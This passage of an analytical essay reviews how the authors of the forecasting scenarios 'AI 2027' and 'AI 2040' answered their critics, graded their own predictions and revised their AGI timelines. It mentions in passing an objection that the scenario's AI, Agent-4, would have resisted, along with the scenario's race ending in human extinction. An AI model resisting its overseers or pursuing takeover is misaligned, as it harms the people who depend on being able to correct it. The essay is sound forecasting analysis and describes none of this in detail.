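| Investors and customers will slow research | Leicht | Rebutted | Nothing | Revenue has beaten the forecast |
| Agent-4 would have resisted | Wei Dai | Conceded | Nothing | None yet |
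| War, a crash or unrest could delay AI | Yitzi | Conceded | Nothing | No depression or invasion of Taiwan by December 2026 |
| The story barely explains the extinction | Kaveh | Unanswered | Nothing | None yet |
| Readers will take the dates for a goal | Ngo | Unanswered in public | Nothing | An Axios reporter's one-line summary left the date out |
| Rules at home should come first | Ngo | Conceded | The group published a post on domestic regulation | None yet |
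| The plan doesn't credit MAIM | Hendrycks | Conceded | An author promised a footnote | Not applicable |
| China won't want the deal | 1a3orn, Krier | Partly conceded to 1a3orn, rebutted to Krier | Nothing | China has not made AI the priority that *AI 2027* expected |
| Governments would gain too much power | Krier | Conceded | Nothing | None yet |
| Growth of 50% a year is implausible | Krier | Rebutted | Nothing | No large effect on GDP by October 2026 |
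| Stockpiled chips make a collapse dangerous | Davidson | Rebutted | Nothing, since a supplement covered it | None yet |
| A full shutdown would be safer | Soares | Rebutted | Nothing | None yet |

If the objection about China counts as conceded, the authors accepted three of the seventeen, conceded six, rebutted six and left two unanswered.

A table like this can mislead through its choice of rows. Zvi's list of ten common objections to *AI 2040* offers a check, because he drew it up for another purpose. Five of the ten have a row above: the doubts about China, state power, economic growth and whether anything short of a shutdown would work, and the complaint that readers can't tell hopes from predictions. The other five are missing:

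- America would never do it. The authors' answer is that a recommendation may assume wise choices.
- The scenario makes too much of the race with China, or too little. Larsen replied that officials already think in terms of a race.
- Events move too fast, or too slowly. The authors would themselves prefer a slower handover to AIs.
- Markets will take care of alignment. The authors reject this, since otherwise nobody would need the plan.
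- Such unlikely things never happen. The authors grant that the plan is unlikely, at 5–20%.

Adding these would give three more rebuttals, two more concessions and no more acceptances. So if the table is selective, it makes the authors look more willing to change their work than they are. Zvi's list is also incomplete, since he found that a large share of the responses in his own open thread fitted none of its ten items.

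Zvi also finds it reassuring that some people call the plan too fast and others too slow. This is weak evidence in its favour, because a plan that is between two groups of critics will annoy both, whether or not either group is right.

### What the authors kept

None of the accepted objections required the authors to give up an essential assumption. In response, the authors explained a title, repaired a model that had not produced the story's date, and wrote a second scenario. When critics challenged the fast takeoff, China's interest in a deal, or the choice of Plan A over a shutdown, the authors argued back or granted a point without changing the work. These few cases show only a pattern, but it fits the suspicion that authors accept corrections to wording, numbers and process and keep what matters most.

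In December 2025 Lifland still defended the assumption that each doubling of AI time horizons gets easier. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project admitted that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to count as an automated coder, meaning one so useful that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. People also disagree about the shape of the time-horizon curve, and different shapes give vastly different dates. titotal had made much the same complaints a year earlier.

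The group now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AIs speed up programmers. If u is today's uplift, U is the uplift of an automated coder and d is the time that u − 1 takes to double, the wait is

d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and five months per doubling. These imply a wait of 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. The old method and a third method, based on revenue, gave similar dates.

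The group thus kept its forecast of early automation while giving up much of the argument that critics had attacked. Kokotajlo is somewhat more confident because three methods agree, and he says he guessed the inputs without working out the answers. But the group concedes that it may have leaned unconsciously towards its existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of a simple version before he chose his own figures for uplift. Because the same few people supplied the inputs to all three methods, the methods are less independent than they appear.

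One innocent explanation for keeping essential assumptions is that authors examine them most before publishing. Davidson's worry supports this, because the answer was ready before he asked, but other cases don't. The authors admit they had done too little work on the last step of the takeoff and on whether AIs will be good at philosophy, and the race ending covers human extinction in a few paragraphs. Each of these topics matters to an ending or a recommendation.

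The work involved partly explains which objections the authors accepted. Lifland told AXRP that the team could adjust the scenario's computing figures late without much trouble, but that a later or slower takeoff would have required a lot of rewriting. The authors do revise their dates when it takes little work, as in their regular forecasts. But the work involved doesn't excuse every omission, since a footnote about Agent-4's passivity would have taken minutes.

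These authors are not unusually stubborn. The forecasters in FRI's study barely changed their views after eight weeks of organised argument. Many other writers have left no record of responses to count. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also used to work at OpenAI, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AGI by 2027 was plausible, but seems to have published no comparable series of replies and gradings. The entrants in the worldbuilding contest had no reason to revise their work. It would be a mistake to compare these authors unfavourably with those who kept silent, because their refusals are easy to find only because they recorded their answers.

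### How the predictions have done

Rejecting an objection is not a fault if the critic was wrong. Many critics of *AI 2027* thought its timeline was too fast, and there is now some evidence on this question.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%. At 75%, something due 20 months after the launch takes about 27 months. The group calculated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if that pace continued.

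| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Chinese lag behind the best American models in mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
| China merges its AI research and gives it most new chips | Starts mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

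The results behind the overall figure vary widely. The best score on the coding test was 72% when the authors wrote the scenario, and it then rose 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, or 19% of the predicted pace. Measured time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a simulated run that matches the story, but at only 66% of the pace in the faulty curve that the authors first published. Correcting the graph therefore improved the scenario's result on this measure.

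The authors also grade their own predictions. In August they dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, one of which was the weak result on the coding test. They may have had good reasons, but this change could account for part of the rise since February. Publishing the August figure both with and without the dropped predictions would show whether it does.

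One of the lowest marks, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up research. After a critic on the blog Second Thoughts singled out this score, one of the authors explained that nobody can observe the speed-up directly. The score was so low mainly because the team had since lowered its estimate of the speed-up in April 2025, when the story begins. The scenario was wrong here, but more about the starting point than about the rate of change.

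Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and ranked *AI 2027* among the most accurate. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Even *AI 2027* was too cautious about revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Eric Schmidt had predicted something of the kind in 2025, and Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

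The authors were right to resist critics who expected much slower progress up to 2026. Alexander had told readers there was about a four-in-five chance that events would run slower than the story, so progress at 70–90% of the story's pace is consistent with his warning. There is less evidence about the rest of the story. Todd notes that, as most forecasters expected, large effects on GDP and employment have not appeared, and no result so far tests whether there will be a takeoff, a treaty or an extinction.

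### Later, then sooner

The authors have moved their dates for AGI both earlier and later since publication. AGI here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
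| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Critics contributed to the first delay. Lifland says he moved from 2031 to 2033 because of the corrections to the timeline model and "downlift", or evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moves the forecast dates earlier again because new measurements indicated that time horizons were doubling faster than the authors had thought, about every four months by Kokotajlo's estimate. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, to cut the time horizon he required of an automated coder from three years to one. His median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

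A much larger change followed in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). That would put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

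In the update, all the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. titotal and Johnson found real faults in the earlier forecast, and the authors were right to fix them in 2025. But if the authors' new expectations are right, those corrections made the forecast less accurate. This can happen when a model has errors that partly cancel out. Fixing the errors that make predicted progress too fast leaves those that make it too slow, which the authors are still looking for.

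METR's estimate is uncertain, though. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times, which, with the same 80% share, would put AI's contribution at 1.2 to 2.4 times. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that other people have also shortened their timelines, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. But many of them were responding to the same report, so their agreement adds little evidence for it.

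The new forecast also conflicts with Plan A's timeline. In *AI 2040*, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election and the deal with China takes effect in 2029. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would arrive before either. Lifland and colleagues now say the ideal would be an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They have in effect added a step to the start of their plan because their assumption about how much time was left no longer looked safe. This change, caused by a measurement rather than a critic's objection, is the clearest exception to the pattern in the table.

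In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) thinks the authors have moved too far. He at first largely confirmed METR's findings, then grew less comfortable with them. One reason for his doubts is that Anthropic's progress may have accelerated partly because the company has more computing power for experiments. If AI were responsible for half of the acceleration instead of 80%, its contribution would fall from 1.7 times to 1.4 times.

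Tadepalli's other objection would hold even if METR's figures were exactly right. Faster AI research is evidence that AI can automate AI research, but it doesn't show that the resulting AIs will soon excel at everything else, which may require data from fields where collecting it is slow. People who expect superintelligence to arrive late usually doubt this step, and METR's report has no evidence on it. The authors' 2025 supplement barely justified it, so a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would confirm the part of their forecast they had worked on most and leave its weakest part untested.
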